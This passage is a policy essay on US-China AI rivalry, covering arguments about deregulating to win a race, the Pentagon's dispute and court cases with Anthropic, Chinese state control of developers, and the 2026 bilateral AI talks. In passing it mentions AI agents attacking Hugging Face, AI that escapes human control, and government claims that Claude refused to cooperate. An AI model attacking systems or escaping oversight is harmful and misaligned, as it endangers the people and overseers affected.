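Abiri, a law professor, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", because a country gives up safety rules in order to win. He argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers a lot, and going faster without them makes the country safer overall.

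Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Arbel and Tokson add that followers learn what to try from a leader's success. OpenAI said little about how its first reasoning model worked, but its release proved that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek soon followed.

If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, slowing American developers down would shrink their lead by less than the length of the delay. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and a law delays them by three months. If Chinese progress didn't depend on theirs, the lead would fall to four months. If half of Chinese progress depended on theirs, Chinese developers would also be delayed by about a month and a half, and the lead would fall only to about five and a half months.

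This is less reassuring if AI begins to speed up its own development. Arbel and Tokson expect competitors to catch up once their systems reach the same stage, unless the returns are exponential. But in the earlier example of accelerating research, a rival that followed the same path four months later fell further behind in ability with every doubling.

Abiri's second point is stronger for some rules than for others. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. Requiring audits and incident reports may well have similarly small effects, but a compulsory 90-day wait is designed to cause delay.

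On the third, he argues that a country that deregulates would endanger other countries as well as itself, by making biological weapons easier to get and, eventually, by creating AI that nobody can control. Companies impose the same kind of externality on each other.

Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) objects to comparing rivalry between companies with rivalry between countries. It describes the leading American and Chinese companies as fighting a nearly zero-sum battle for market share, while countries can all grow richer from a technology as general as electricity. It therefore calls projecting the companies' battle onto states "tempting, although misleading". The objection works well for economic growth, but less well for military power, where one country's gain can be another's loss.

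Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that talk of a race "manufactures" a security dilemma by making each country's investment look aggressive to the other. This resembles the kind of misunderstanding Butterfield described. If Herz was right, however, two great powers with no authority above them would have reason to worry about each other's AI even if nobody talked of a race.

### Self-interested and right

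Defenders of the companies can point out that the rivalry between the United States and China is real, even if the companies profit from talking about it. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so OpenAI didn't invent that date. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

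Some positions on China have also cost companies money. Anthropic reportedly expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue when it cut off Chinese-owned customers in 2025.

The reply is convincing about the rivalry, but it doesn't justify every request a company makes. Officials also have to ask whether the policy would help against China and whether something less generous to the company would work as well. Faster permits for power plants pass this test fairly easily, but an exemption from incident reporting doesn't, because the government learns from those reports about dangers that a foreign rival could exploit.

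The focus on China can also mislead officials about where the danger comes from. Four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the treasury secretary said in an interview that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" and that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

### What Washington can do to a developer

Governments buy from developers, fund them, restrict them and sometimes try to command them. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American developers, as Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. At the rate it was earning in August 2026, Anthropic made $200 million in a little over a day. The department's spending therefore gives it limited influence over the largest developers, but it has other powers.

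MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains that the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the department bar its products from contractors' work for the military. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's cooperation, so they were treating Claude as essential while also treating it as too risky to buy.

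Hegseth had earlier said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson. A buyer who thinks this will prefer suppliers that set fewer conditions. By 1 May the department had arranged to use products from xAI, Google and six other companies, but not Anthropic, in its classified systems. Competition for government business can put pressure on safety limits even if every supplier would rather keep them.

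Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | The government's concern was reasonable, and this law doesn't require malicious intent |
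| Effect | Blocks one designation | Leaves the other in force |

The California judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In Washington, the government told the appeals court that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

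Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Until Anthropic wins, contractors that use Claude in federal work face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

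Seventeen former national security officials have supported Anthropic, arguing that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI while it competes with China, and that developers will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if the department can punish them for doing so. Concern about China is therefore an argument both for removing Anthropic's limits and for tolerating them.

The dispute hasn't ruined Anthropic. Harris and Cho report that contractors became more cautious but public use of Claude surged. A company with millions of other customers can survive refusing a demand from its government, at least while courts limit how the government can respond.

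The US government can also restrict a developer's foreign sales. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls 18 days later. The government can evidently act quickly against a frontier developer without a new law, but export controls don't limit what a company trains or uses in the United States.

### Beijing's hold over Chinese developers

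Chinese developers have less room to refuse their government. Since 2023 they have had to pass security assessments before offering chatbots to the public, and a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. Beijing can also decide who may own them. In 2026 it stopped Meta from buying an AI agent company founded in China, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials have reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, where they might reveal secrets or take other jobs.

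Government control doesn't always make Chinese companies faster. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model in 2025 after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips, which didn't work well enough. Beijing accepted slower progress by one company to depend less on American suppliers.

Close ties between companies and governments make intentions harder to judge. A Chinese developer that copies an American model may simply want to save money, but American officials can't be sure that Beijing didn't encourage it. Chinese officials can have the same doubt about an American developer that sells to the Pentagon. Ordinary commercial competition then looks like preparation for a conflict between states.

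### Racing through companies

Simulation games suggest that governments naturally come to rely on companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Teams playing governments often raced by supporting their companies and counting on those companies' progress. The paper relies on facilitators' observations, and the game's rules limit what players can try. It shows that people given these roles find the strategy attractive, but not how often real governments will choose it.

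A government that relies on its companies in this way has a reason not to slow them, because it can't make its foreign rival slow down too. In the stag hunt at the start, restraint made sense only if the other side was more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If Washington thinks China is 70% likely to hold back, it should slow its companies. Lobbyists can reverse that decision without proving that China will race, since they only need to lower Washington's estimate to 60%.

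When Chinese officials see Washington refuse to slow American companies, they have less reason to expect American restraint, and so less reason to slow Chinese companies.

A government might compromise on a weaker rule. In Gan's model of three companies, a common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay achieves only about 40% of the risk reduction of the best common rule. Amodei estimates that the usual American lead over China is 12 months at most. If the United States insisted on keeping its lead, it could therefore get less than half the benefit of slowing down unless China slowed too.

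### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. After they met again in September, both governments announced talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which use almost identical terms. On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments would also share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

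Six days later his government tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, so the new rule requires a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. It exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, which gives them an advantage over foreign competitors in those markets. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

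American officials regard the controls as protection, but the chips they withhold could also run Chinese hospitals and factories. In early December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Dean Acheson gave a similar reassurance about NATO, and Chinese planners who have just lost access to more chips may not find Colby's convincing.

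After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

The agreement covers how armies use AI and leaves companies free to develop it as fast as before. In the same interview, Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead". Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins". This fits the idea that Washington declines to slow its companies because it sees a race with China. But Trump also said he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", so he might reject a slowdown even if China had no AI industry.

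Beijing doesn't appear to have answered Amodei's slowdown proposal directly. In its September statement, it promised to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits but didn't mention the pace of development. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If so, Chinese leaders have reason to suspect that a joint slowdown would preserve the American lead, especially while the chip controls remain. Washington would probably have to offer something in return for a slowdown, such as access to chips, which Anthropic has argued against.

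A narrower agreement may be easier. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common requirements would reassure each government that its companies weren't the only ones bearing the burden. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of talks would be on 27 November, but neither side appears to have published results by early December.

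Even the incident channel depends on what governments require of companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that makes major developers report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. In mid-November they had not yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). California already requires incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. If Congress rejects that bill for fear of falling behind China, Washington will also have a harder time warning Beijing when an American system escapes.
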